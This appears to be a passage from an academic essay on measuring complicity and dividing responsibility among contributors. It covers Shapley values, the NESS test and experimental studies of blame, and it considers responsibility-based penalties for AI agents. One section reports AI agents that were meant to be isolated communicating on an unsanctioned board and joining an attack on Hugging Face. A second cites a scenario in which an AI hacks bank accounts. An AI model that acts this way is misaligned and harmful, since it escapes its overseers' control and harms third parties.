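Friedenberg and Halpern start with the fishermen as a group, comparing the situation as its members believed it to be with every other situation the group could have brought about by coordinating. Group blame has the same form as individual blameworthiness, with δ as the fall in the probability of the harm and c as the cost of coordinating plus the cost of the acts that follow. If no two fishermen speak the same language, the cost of coordinating is very high and the group's blame is close to 0. If they could have agreed at low cost to fine anyone who overfished, it may be close to 1. Friedenberg and Halpern don't model how the agreement would come about. Someone also has to supply the cost of each possible result, and the group's blame depends heavily on the costs chosen.

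To divide the blame, they require three things:

- The members' scores add up to the score of the whole group.
- Renaming the members doesn't change anyone's score.
- If a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one scenario as in another, her own score is at least as high.

Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. Each member's score is

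Σ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × (blame of S − blame of S without her),

summed over all the subgroups S that include her, where n is the size of the whole group and |S| the size of the subgroup. If the fishermen are all alike and the group's blame is about 1, each of them gets about 1/100. That is small, but it is enormously larger than the individual score.

Friedenberg and Halpern divide the blame among everybody who could have helped to prevent the harm, whereas the Shapley column in the table divides the harm only among members who voted for the order. In their worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees is good, and the harm is its failure. Five members vote no. One of them believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, that any n members could raise everybody's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure at a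 cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000. Given those beliefs, the group's blame is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073. If changing her vote had cost 500, the group's blame would be the same and hers would rise to about 0.120.

Weakening the social pressure to 3n points lowers the group's blame to 0.317 but raises hers to 0.079. The group could have done less, but her own vote mattered more, so she bears a larger share of the smaller total.

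Another member with the same beliefs and costs votes yes. She still gets a score of about 0.022, one seventh of the group's blame of 0.157 in her case. By her own beliefs she is exactly as much to blame as each of her colleagues, because the remaining blame is for nobody having lobbied. That seems right as a description of group failure, but it makes a rather weak penalty, since an agent's choice depends on the difference between the scores of its options. Voting yes lowers the score by only 0.073 − 0.022 = 0.051, which at λ = 10 is worth about half a unit of reward.

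Some philosophers reject the requirement that the shares add up. Friedenberg and Halpern cite D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew, where the flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and no ingredient has a particular portion of it. Legal practice is mixed. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one wrongdoer, who then has to pursue the others for their part. But in 2016 Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to accidents in which each person's act affects the damage done by the next, and found that it fits some earlier court decisions fairly well.

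### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers deal with redundant contributors using the NESS test, under which an act counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the idea in 1959, and Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s. In the 11–0 vote, any six votes were enough to pass the order, and removing one of those six leaves too few, so every vote is a cause. The test sets some of the actual votes aside without requiring anyone to imagine that a colleague voted differently.

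Pre-emption is harder to handle. Halpern uses a case of Wright's in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking seem to form a sufficient set for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking already guarantee that she dies, either from the poison or from something else first. He objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined and that a proper definition requires structural equations.

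Sander Beckers gives such a definition in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows whatever values the other variables take. He thinks earlier attempts to formalize the test went wrong. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), he objects that under Halpern's version an act can fail to count as a cause even when the outcome plainly depends on it, for instance when a supervisor shoots someone because his trainee did not.

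*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees 2009) turns the test into a number by counting. In its example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, though any two could have done so. Three pairs were each sufficient, and each walker belongs to two of them, so each gets 2 of the 6 memberships, or 1/3. In the committee's 11–0 vote, every member belongs to the same number of sets of six, so each member's share is 1/11. These shares equal the Shapley value whenever all the votes carry the same weight.

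The measures give different results when contributors are unequal. Braham and van Hees describe a committee of five in which a proposal passes if member 1 supports it or if at least three of the others do. All five support it. If only minimal sufficient sets count, meaning those with no unnecessary members, member 1 gets a share of 1/13 and the others get 3/13 each, even though she could have passed the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees therefore count every sufficient set in which a member is necessary, whether or not everybody else in the set is. That gives member 1 a share of 11/23 and the others 3/23 each. The Shapley value gives her 3/5 and the others 1/10 each. The degree of responsibility is 1/3 for everyone, because two changes are enough to make any of the five decisive. Braham and van Hees remark that this last measure reflects how many other causes there were and isn't a share.

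They also object to one of Shapley's original axioms, which concerns what happens when two games are combined into one. They see no reason why the causal shares in two separate events should determine the shares in a combined event. Friedenberg and Halpern don't rely on that axiom, because Young's proof doesn't use it. But the Shapley value still satisfies the axiom, so the different proof does little to answer anyone who thinks the axiom is wrong for causation.

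The results of the counting method also depend on what is counted. If three firms each dump a toxin into a river, and any one toxin would have killed the fish, each firm's share is 1/3. If firm 1 then buys firm 3 and dumps both toxins itself, counting firms gives 1/2 each, although the same toxins enter the river. Braham and van Hees instead count each firm's separate acts, which gives 2/3 for firm 1 and 1/3 for firm 2. They treat quantities in the same way. If one firm dumps 2 litres, another dumps half a litre and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish, they divide the toxin into five half-litre acts and get shares of 4/5 and 1/5. Yet the second firm could not have killed the fish by itself, and they would have died without its discharge. Halpern points out, in a similar case, that such a firm counts as a cause only if the larger one could have dumped some intermediate amount. If the larger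 firm could only dump all of its toxin or none, the smaller firm's discharge could not have affected whether the fish died.

A member can also vote for a harm and get no share of it. Braham and van Hees imagine five voters with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, where a proposal needs 51. The first three vote for a harmful proposal. The first two have 55 together, and the third voter's share is 0 because his 15 isn't necessary to any sufficient set. He reaches only 50 with the first voter and 35 with the second. They think he may be just as blameworthy as the others, because his vote would have been a cause if one more colleague had joined, and he was lucky that none did.

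Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, doubt that causation comes in degrees that could be measured. They list at least seven kinds of proposal for measuring it, which give very different results, and see no good way to choose among them. They think some other quantity often explains what degrees of causation were supposed to explain. If one person's chemicals caused most of the pollution in a lake and another's caused a drop of it, the first person is more culpable because he caused more pollution, and we need not add that he was more of a cause. This helps less with the committee, where the harm can't be divided into parts caused by particular votes. Their criticism counts against anyone who claims to have found the true shares. A designer can accept it and still use a score, but then has to justify that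 choice by how the penalty makes an agent behave.

### Parfit's miners

Derek Parfit tested the idea of shares in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his First Rescue Mission, floodwater threatens a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Three people are already on their way. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place.

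Suppose you can either join three others in rescuing a hundred people, who would be saved even without you, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share of the lives saved, joining counts as saving 25 lives and going elsewhere as saving 10, so you should join. But then the ten die, whereas all 110 people live if you go elsewhere. Parfit concludes that the share-of-the-total view is mistaken and that you should ask what difference your own act would make.

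Penalties concern harms, so the following case, which is not Parfit's own, reverses his. Four people are about to kill a hundred. An agent can join them as an unnecessary fifth, or it can kill ten other people on its own. If it joins, a hundred people die and its share is 100/5 = 20. If it kills the ten, 110 people die but its share is 10, so an agent that minimises its share of deaths kills the ten.

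The degree of responsibility does worse. By the formula above, when five people contribute to a harm that needs only four, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the harm is a hundred deaths, the penalty for joining is 50 and the penalty for killing ten people alone is 10, so the agent kills the ten. Under the but-for test and blameworthiness, joining carries no penalty and killing the ten carries a penalty of 10, so the agent joins.

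Giving the agent the option to refuse both jobs helps only if it prefers to refuse. Refusing scores 0 on every measure, and a sensible designer would make sure that it is always possible. But suppose either job is worth 15 to the agent before penalties, and each death in its score subtracts 1. Refusing is then worth 0, joining is worth −5 and killing the ten is worth +5. The agent therefore takes the job that kills ten more people, although nobody extra would die if it refused.

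Someone who takes complicity very seriously could accept the verdict. Perhaps taking part in a massacre is worse than a smaller killing, however little difference your part made, but I think few people would say this to the families of the ten.

Another reply is that shares describe causation, and responsibility doesn't have to be divided in the same way. Braham and van Hees themselves say, citing Parfit, that a person may have a partial share in causing something and full responsibility for it. But this makes the mirror case harder, because if each of the five is fully responsible for a hundred deaths, the penalty for joining is 100 and killing the ten looks even more attractive.

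Parfit argues that a redundant contributor's act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, joining the four is wrong, but the view doesn't express that wrong as a number of deaths that an agent could weigh against other deaths.

Beckers's account of responsibility suggests a more workable repair. He notes that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look at whether an agent minimised the probability of the outcome, while Braham and van Hees, in later work, look at whether it minimised the probability of causing the outcome. These criteria conflict, so Beckers ranks them. An agent should first minimise the probability of the outcome and then, if it still has a choice, minimise the probability of causing it. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same instant, neither could have prevented the death, but each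 could have avoided causing it, so both can be responsible.

If the ranking is applied to numbers of deaths, which goes slightly beyond Beckers's definition, it gives the right answer in every case. In Parfit's rescue, the agent goes to save the ten. In the mirror case, it doesn't kill the ten, and since joining and refusing lead to the same hundred deaths, it refuses.

A weighted sum can only approximate such a ranking. Suppose an agent's penalty is λ₁ for each extra death that its act brings about plus λ₂ for each death in its share. The penalty is 20λ₂ for joining the four and 10λ₁ + 10λ₂ for killing the ten, so the agent avoids killing the ten as long as λ₁ is greater than λ₂. If the group is killing a thousand people, the agent's share is 200 and λ₁ has to be more than 19 times λ₂. No fixed ratio works for every size of harm. But λ₁ can be set high enough for most cases without changing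 the penalty for redundant contributions, since λ₁ doesn't apply when the agent's act makes no difference. This is an advantage over using a share alone.

### Seven hundred agents

Groups of software agents can be far larger than committees. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

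Suppose that one agent would have been enough. This is purely an assumption, since the number that took part doesn't reveal how many the attack needed. With m = 700 and q = 1, the measures give:

- **But-for test:** 0 for every agent.
- **Degree of responsibility:** 1/(700 − 1 + 1) = 1/700 each. When one contributor is enough, this measure and an equal share are the same.
- **Shapley value and Braham and van Hees's share:** 1/700 each.
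- **Blameworthiness:** close to 0 for any agent that expected at least one other to succeed.
- **Group blame:** perhaps close to 1 for the group, as agents that were already exchanging messages could have coordinated cheaply. Friedenberg and Halpern would divide it among all 1,200, including those that didn't attack, which comes to something like 1/1,200 each.

With λ = 10, a score of 1/700 gives an agent a penalty of about 0.014. Deterring an agent that gains 3 from joining would require λ above 2,100, but an agent with that λ would give up almost anything to avoid sole responsibility for a trivial harm.

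If the attack had instead needed all 700 agents, each would score 1 on the but-for test and on the degree of responsibility, but still 1/700 on the Shapley value. If it had needed 350, each agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/351.

Responsibility also depends on who counts as the contributor. If the 700 attacks are acts of one company, Braham and van Hees's method of adding up separate acts gives that company a share of 700 × 1/700 = 1. If the agents run on the same model, a change in training changes all of them, so the harm depends on the training even though it doesn't depend on any single agent.

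## Do these measures capture what makes someone complicit?

Suppose two burglars empty a house while a third man waits at the end of the lane, ready to phone them if anyone comes. Nobody comes, and the burglary goes as it would have gone without him. A criminal court would still convict him as an accomplice. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that an accomplice gave assistance or encouragement, but not that it affected the outcome. Alabama's supreme court took much the same view in 1894, in the case of a judge named Tally who had told a telegraph operator not to deliver a message warning a man that Tally's brothers-in-law were coming to kill him. The court said it was enough that Tally had made the killing easier, even if the man would have died anyway.

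The lookout's causal score depends on how somebody models the evening. Let B = 1 if the burglars break in, L = 1 if the lookout keeps watch and P = 1 if someone passes. The burglary succeeds if

B = 1 and either P = 0 or L = 1.

Nobody passed, so the burglary doesn't depend on whether the lookout kept watch (L). But Chockler and Halpern's definition lets us set P to 1, so that someone does pass, and then the burglary depends on L. This takes one change, so the lookout's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

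We can now add a variable A for whether the lookout phones a warning. A = 1 only if he is watching and someone passes, and the burglary fails if someone passes and A = 0. This model describes the same evening in slightly more detail, but the lookout is no longer a cause and scores 0. He never phoned, and part (b) of the causal test has to hold when we reset A to its actual value of 0. With a passer-by and no warning, the burglary fails even though he is at his post. His Shapley value is also 0 if the burglars could do the job by themselves, because he then adds nothing in whatever order the three men join. Mu and Najib point out that an agent who contributes nothing gets no share under their own Shapley-based score.

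Measures that assess the unneeded lookout at the time he acts assign him more blame. Suppose there was a 30% chance that someone would pass. The burglary would have succeeded with probability 0.7 without him and 1 with him, so he raised its probability by 0.3. That is also his blameworthiness before any discount for costs. His degree of blame in the finer model is 0.3 too, because he would be decisive and score 1 if someone passed, and would score 0 otherwise. So the unneeded lookout is a problem for a penalty calculated afterwards from what happened, but much less of one for a penalty the agent faces when it decides whether to stand in the lane.

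The harder case is a lookout who knows he is unnecessary, say because the house is on an island that nobody will visit until spring. He comes along because the others invited him. In the finer model he scores 0 on all of these measures, but many people would still call him complicit.

Causal scores can also be positive for people who did nothing wrong. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) opens with a siege in London in which three marksmen shot dead a barrister who had aimed his gun at the police. The post-mortem found three wounds, any one of which could have killed him. Each marksman therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the death, but the inquest ruled that all of them had fired lawfully.

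### Does complicity need a causal contribution?

In "Complicity and Causality" (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, the principal directly and the accomplice through what the principal does. On this view, the man on the island is an accomplice only if he affected the burglars somehow, perhaps by steadying their nerves. This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, since company usually has some effect on people committing a crime. The model above leaves out this effect because it has no variable for the burglars' confidence.

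Michael Moore, in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), doubts that accomplice liability is a separate category. Some accomplices cause the harm, and we can blame them for that as we would anyone else. Others only make the harm likelier, or try to help and fail, but people who act alone can do these things too. If Moore is right, a good account of causing, risking and attempting would fully account for complicity. This is the most encouraging view for someone who wants to build a penalty from the existing measures, which already cover causing and risking.

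Christopher Kutz takes the opposite view in *Complicity* (2000). His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no crewman's own contribution made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz thinks each crewman is still accountable for the firestorm because he intentionally took part in the bombing. On his account, a person is complicit if he intends to do his part in a joint act, however little difference his part makes and even if he doesn't want the result. The clerk who drafts the committee's order because it is his job is doing his part, and so is the man on the island.

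Kutz's account works less well when people don't act jointly, as with drivers whose exhaust adds up to a harm none of them planned. Causal scores handle the drivers fairly naturally, but they work badly for the bomber crews at Dresden. A huge number of crews would probably have had to stay home before one more crew's absence made a difference, so each crewman's degree of responsibility is close to 0.

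The two sides also disagree about whether contributors divide responsibility. According to *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020), the legal theory of complicity implies that two people who shoot a victim at the same moment each bear more than half the responsibility of a lone killer. Any score that divides a fixed total between equal contributors gives each exactly half. Chockler and Halpern's measure has no fixed total, but it also gives each shooter 1/2 if either shot would have been enough to kill.

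### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin try to grade complicity directly in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the aid that relief agencies gave to refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide, where some of the killers controlled the camps and lived off the supplies. Their formula is

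blameworthiness = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP).

- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the principal's wrong is.
- RF, the responsibility factor, is how far the helper is responsible for his own act of helping. It depends on whether he acted voluntarily, whether he knew that he was contributing and whether he knew that what he contributed to was wrong.
- CF, the contribution factor, is how much the act contributes. This includes how essential it was, or might have been, and how close it was to the wrong itself.
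- SP, the shared purpose factor, is how far the helper shares the principal's aim.

The result is blameworthiness *pro tanto*, which means before anyone weighs it against the good that the act does.

The first lookout's score can be worked out with illustrative numbers, assuming that each factor runs from 0 to 1. The burglary has a badness of 0.4. The lookout acted freely and knew what was going on, so RF is 1. His contribution was slight, so CF is 0.1. He wanted the burglary to succeed because he was getting a share, so SP is 0.8. His score is (1 × 0.4 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.8) = 0.84, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the burglars had forced him to keep watch, RF might be 0.1 and his score would fall to 0.084. A taxi driver who disapproves of burglary but knowingly drives the men to the house might have CF = 0.5 and SP = 0, which gives 0.2.

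The relief agencies resemble the driver. They knew what was happening to some of the supplies and didn't share the killers' purpose, so their score comes entirely from the first term. That term can still be large, because genocide is about as bad as anything can be.

A causal score could replace only one of the four factors, the contribution factor (CF). The designer of a penalty has to supply the badness factor separately. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame covers the part of the responsibility factor (RF) that concerns knowledge, but not whether the agent acted freely. The causal scores don't measure shared purpose.

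Oddly, BF appears only in the formula's first term, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose and sharing a murderer's purpose add the same amount unless whoever fills in SP allows for the difference. The equation is also in effect a checklist, because Lepora and Goodin give no procedure for measuring CF or SP from a description of an event, whereas Chockler and Halpern give one for causal responsibility. Small changes in SP change the score a lot. With SP at 0.3, the lookout's score falls from 0.84 to 0.34.

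### Putting intention into the model

Shared purpose is the hardest factor to calculate, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner formally define intention in the same paper as their blameworthiness formula. Their definition uses the agent's probabilities and utility function. To test whether the agent acted in order to affect an outcome, we hold that outcome fixed at what the act would produce, whatever the agent does. If some alternative is then at least as good for the agent as the act, the agent was acting in order to affect that outcome. We have to use the smallest set of outcomes that meets this condition, so that irrelevant ones don't count as intended. The agent intends a particular result if it also likes that result best among those it thought the act could produce.

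For example, suppose the lookout gets a flat fee for keeping watch. If we hold the success of the burglary fixed, he still prefers to keep watch, because otherwise he loses the fee. So he doesn't intend the burglary to succeed. Now suppose he gets a third of whatever the burglars take, whether or not he keeps watch. With success fixed, he has no reason to keep watch, so he does intend the burglary to succeed, as a means to the money. The definition therefore separates a helper who needs the crime to succeed from one who is merely willing to help. The law has also drawn this distinction. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must want the crime to succeed and act to make it succeed. English law requires an intention to assist or encourage.

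However, the definition has a problem with redundant contributions. Suppose a committee member hopes the villagers will suffer, and votes for the order certain that the other ten will vote for it too. His vote cannot affect the harm, so voting for the order was no better for him than voting against it, even before we held anything fixed. By this definition he doesn't intend the harm, though he would if he thought there was even the smallest chance that his vote would decide the outcome. A complicity penalty that used this definition to cover what the causal scores miss would fail in the same case as those scores, when the agent is sure its help isn't needed.

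Sander Beckers's account of responsibility leaves out intention. Like Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, it therefore doesn't distinguish the member who hopes for the suffering from a colleague who regrets it. It also requires the act to have caused the outcome, so a lookout whom the model doesn't count as a cause isn't responsible, even if he was sure that the burglars would need him.

### How people judge contributors

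Psychologists have tested how closely people's judgments follow Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which they call pivotality. Nearly all the experiments involve teams and committees in which everyone is a principal, so they bear more on how much a contribution counts than on what it is to help with someone else's wrong.

An early finding went against the formula. Two members of a team both fail at a task. If the team needed only one of them to succeed, each was decisive and has a pivotality of 1. If it needed both, each has a pivotality of 1/2, because the other would have had to succeed as well. Participants nevertheless held the members more responsible when the team had needed both. Lagnado and colleagues explain this by adding a second quantity, criticality, which measures how important a person seemed before anybody acted:

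criticality = 1 − p(team succeeds if she fails) / p(team succeeds if she succeeds).

When a two-person team needs both members to succeed, one member's failure makes the team's success impossible, so her criticality is 1. When it needs only one and her teammate has an even chance of succeeding, her criticality is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. The experiment varied pivotality and criticality separately by changing the task and who succeeded at it, and both affected judgments. The formula gives the lookout in the burglary a criticality of 0.3, although nobody came down the lane.

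In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (2015), Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum showed 208 people votes by committees of three or five members, varying the number of votes needed, each member's party and who voted which way. Each participant saw 17 of the 170 resulting situations and rated members' responsibility for the result from 0 to 100. Ratings rose with pivotality, but in the fullest regression, going from a pivotality of 0.2 to 1 added only about 12 points, whereas the formula multiplies the score by five. Whether the other members had voted the same way mattered more. A member who voted alone got about 22 points more than one who voted with all four colleagues, with the other factors held constant. Participants also gave members more responsibility for passing a policy than for blocking one.

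*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on what explains such ratings. Its model predicts responsibility from how important a vote was to the result and how surprising it was, on the theory that a surprising vote reveals something about the voter's character. In the first experiment, 40 people rated the importance and surprisingness of votes in 27 committee decisions. Two of these decisions show how the formal measures differ. In one, a policy needed all five votes and got them. In the other, it needed one vote and got exactly one. The member being rated was decisive both times, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives him 1 in each case, while the Shapley value gives him 1/5 in the first and 1 in the second. Participants rated the lone vote about 22 points more important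 than the vote in the unanimous decision. They seem to care both about whether a vote was decisive and about how many others voted the same way, and neither formula includes both.

The second experiment appears to use the same 208 people and 170 situations as the 2015 study, so it doesn't independently confirm that study's results. A model of importance alone, based on pivotality and the number of contributors, correlated with the average ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.29 for surprise alone and 0.77 for the full model.

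The third and fourth experiments matter most for complicity, because participants answered two different questions about policies that people think are wrong. In the third, Langenhoff and colleagues kept 236 of 314 recruits after checks. One group judged how responsible members were for changing the font of government documents to Arial, a second judged how responsible they were for bringing back corporal punishment in schools, and a third judged how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. Raising pivotality from 0 to 1 added about 38 points of responsibility for the font change. It added about 9 points for corporal punishment, with a 95% interval from −6 to 23, so it may have had no effect. The estimated effect on wrongness was −0.1, and the average wrongness rating was 89 out of 100 whatever the other members did.

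In the fourth experiment, 50 people each judged 24 votes in committees of five, where a policy needed two votes. Between two and five members voted for it, and the six kinds of policy ranged from harmless to very bad. The averages for the 24 votes correlated as follows:

| | Pivotality | Badness of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the result | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Wrongness of the vote | −0.18 | 0.96 |

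Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts the first row very well, this time for bad policies too. The layout probably explains some of this fit. Participants rated a vote's importance just before its responsibility, on the same screen, and the two ratings correlated at 0.99. The third experiment is the better guide to what people think unprompted, because each person answered only one kind of question.

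Even in the fourth experiment, responsibility ratings fall more slowly than the formula implies. In the fitted regressions, a member's rating drops by about 32 points, from the low eighties to the low fifties, as the vote goes from 2–3 to 5–0, while pivotality drops from 1 to 1/4. In the committee example, a score of 1/4 is too low to deter a member, but a score of about 0.5, in line with the ratings, would still deter her.

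The second row of the table is a bigger difficulty. Complicity is a kind of wrongdoing, so it is closer to the question of whether a vote was wrong than to the question of who was responsible for the result. People judge a redundant vote to be hardly less wrong than one that was needed. A penalty based on the degree of responsibility would therefore vary fourfold across votes that participants thought about equally wrong. This partly supports Kutz. But people may think a vote is wrong because of what it reveals about the voter, as Langenhoff and colleagues suggest, without holding the voter accountable for the whole outcome.

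### Helping, advising and giving orders

Accomplices often influence other people rather than cause the outcome directly. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu studied how people judge such influence in three experiments with 50 people each. In the first, five members of a club voted on a proposal, and one or two of them could sometimes see another member's vote before casting their own. Participants rated each member's responsibility from 0 to 10. The average was 8.34 for members who knew that others could see their vote, 7.90 for those who could be seen but didn't know it, and 7.57 for those who voted independently. Oddly, members who saw another's vote were also rated higher than independent voters, at 8.17. Some participants explained that seeing another vote gave them more power to swing the result.

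The third experiment replaced watching with advice from a mentor, and mentors were rated about one point more responsible than both the people they advised and the independent voters. In the first experiment, a visible voter's rating did not clearly depend on whether the watchers voted the same way, averaging 8.02 when none did and 8.13 when all did. This resembles the rule in *Jogee* that encouragement counts whether or not it had an effect. When the second experiment replaced the voters with gears, a gear that could turn others was rated more responsible the more of them it turned, so the rule may apply only to people.

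A causal model can represent one member's influence on another's vote, but only if that influence succeeds. Suppose that all five members vote for a proposal that needs three votes, and that two of them copy the first. If she had voted against it, they would have too, and the proposal would have failed. Her degree of responsibility is 1, and each of the other four gets 1/2. If the two had made up their own minds, all five would have scored 1/3. The order of voting can also affect blame. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy found in 2015 that when people vote one after another, others blame the pivotal voter most for an unfair result. A model in which everyone votes independently gives the same score to everyone who voted for that result.

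When someone acts on an order, it can be unclear who the main author is. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* considers a group that orders one of its members to do something, where the member can refuse but won't act without the order. Under some of the measures it defines, the group is responsible because the order raised the worst-case probability of the outcome. This fits most people's intuition that giving the order was itself risky.

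Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked who people blame when the one giving the order is a person and the one carrying it out is an AI system. In their first study, 50 people read about a user who tells an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI as much more causal than the user (80 against 42 out of 100) and more to blame (78 against 45). The second study added two versions, one in which the user orders the hacking and one in which the AI sets the goal as well:

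| | Causal rating: AI / user | Blame: AI / user |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 |
| AI chooses both | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the outcome depended about equally on the user and the AI. A but-for test would give each a score of 1. Participants still blamed the user nearly twice as much, even though the AI did the hacking and was closer to the harm. Carro and Lagnado note that in earlier research with two humans in these roles, people usually saw the person who carried out the act as the main cause. They suggest that participants saw the AI as a tool under the user's control. Similarly, criminal law treats someone who commits a crime through an innocent agent, such as a child, as the principal.

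In later studies, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI when the two swapped roles and did the same thing. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's. This second result fits poorly with any score that divides a fixed total, where a third contributor would normally reduce everyone's share.

These ratings all come from people reading a few lines about an invented case, mostly the same story about hacking, and a penalty needn't match them. But they suggest that the agent's freedom to choose the means strongly affects blame, and Chockler and Halpern's measures leave out that freedom unless the modeller adds it.

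### The scales that AI developers publish

AI developers have to weigh the same factors when they tell a model what it may help with. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats direct harm as worse than facilitated harm, and it holds the model to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what someone instructs it to do. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more culpable than one who does it on the client's instructions. Carro and Lagnado's participants made a similar distinction between an AI that chose to hack and one that followed an order to hack.

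Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine the same request coming from a thousand different users and to choose the best response to all of them. Some information is worth giving even if most people asking mean harm, because the harm is small or the information is easy to find. Other requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. This is close to an expected score, which counts both the probability of contributing to a harm and the size of that harm. It also partly avoids the problem of redundancy, because a policy covering many cases can make a difference even when a single answer doesn't.

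The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec draw the line between doing and helping differently. They forbid the assistant to take illegal actions itself or to facilitate or encourage other people's wrongdoing, but they leave room for general information that stops short of instructions. Help that would otherwise be fine becomes unacceptable once the user has made a harmful purpose clear. For example, giving directions to a shop that sells knives is fine until the user says he wants to stab someone. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the contribution is the same but the responsibility factor is higher, because the assistant now knows what it is contributing to.

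Neither document quantifies any of this, and Anthropic's departs from the causal scores on redundancy. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, on the grounds that such attempts have traditionally needed many people to cooperate. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. If a thousand soldiers obey and ten would have been enough, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/991.

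## Would a penalty on responsibility act as an agent-relative constraint?

A soldier follows an agent-relative rule if he refuses to fire on protesters whatever the rest of his regiment does. The simplest kind of score that a designer could subtract from an agent's reward can't produce this behaviour.

### Why a fixed baseline drops out

The simplest score for an act is the harm that happens if the agent does it, minus the harm that happens if the agent does some baseline act instead, such as nothing. Let H(a) be the total expected harm if the agent does a, whoever inflicts that harm and however other people react. Let b be the baseline. Then

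score(a) = H(a) − H(b),

and the agent chooses a to maximise

reward(a) − λ × [H(a) − H(b)] = reward(a) − λ × H(a) + λ × H(b).

The last term, λ × H(b), is the same whichever act the agent chooses, so it cancels when the agent compares two acts. The agent therefore chooses as if it were maximising reward(a) − λ × H(a), which penalises it for all harm by anybody. The penalty is agent-neutral in effect, even though the score looks like a measure of the agent's own contribution. Changing the baseline from "do nothing" to "vote for every order" would not change any of the agent's choices. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness, without its discount for costs, is the special case in which b is the least harmful act available.

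People who design groups of learning agents have long known this and consider it an advantage. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer wanted many agents to pursue one overall objective, G. If every agent in a large group receives G as its reward, its own effect on G is lost among everyone else's, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes as a signal-to-noise problem. Their remedy is a difference reward, which is G minus a term that the agent's own move can't affect. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, call a reward "factored" if it ranks an agent's moves in the same order as G does, and note that every difference reward is factored.

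The version they use most is the "wonderful life utility", named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. It subtracts from G the value G would have had if the agent's move were replaced by some fixed move, and it stays factored whatever the fixed move is. The subtraction makes the common aim easier to learn without changing it. In one test, 20 agents each chose a bin for one item, and the group tried to use as few bins as possible. With G as everyone's reward, the agents used 7.84 bins on average, and no run came within one bin of the best result. With the difference reward, they used 3.32 on average, and 72% of runs came within one bin of the best result.

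### Killing one to stop five killings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights", under which everyone should minimise the total number of rights violations. This theory could justify punishing a man known to be innocent if that would calm a murderous mob. Nozick thought rights were instead side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal.

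Suppose an agent can stop others from killing five people by killing one person itself, and the baseline is to refuse. The plain score for killing is the one death if it kills minus the five deaths if it refuses, or 1 − 5 = −4. The penalty subtracts λ times this score from the reward, so with λ = 10 it adds 40 to the agent's reward for killing.

The designer could cut the score off at zero, so that an agent never earns a bonus for doing better than the baseline. Killing and refusing would then both score 0. The penalty would no longer reward killing, but it wouldn't discourage it either, so an agent whose reward gives any weight to saving lives will still kill.

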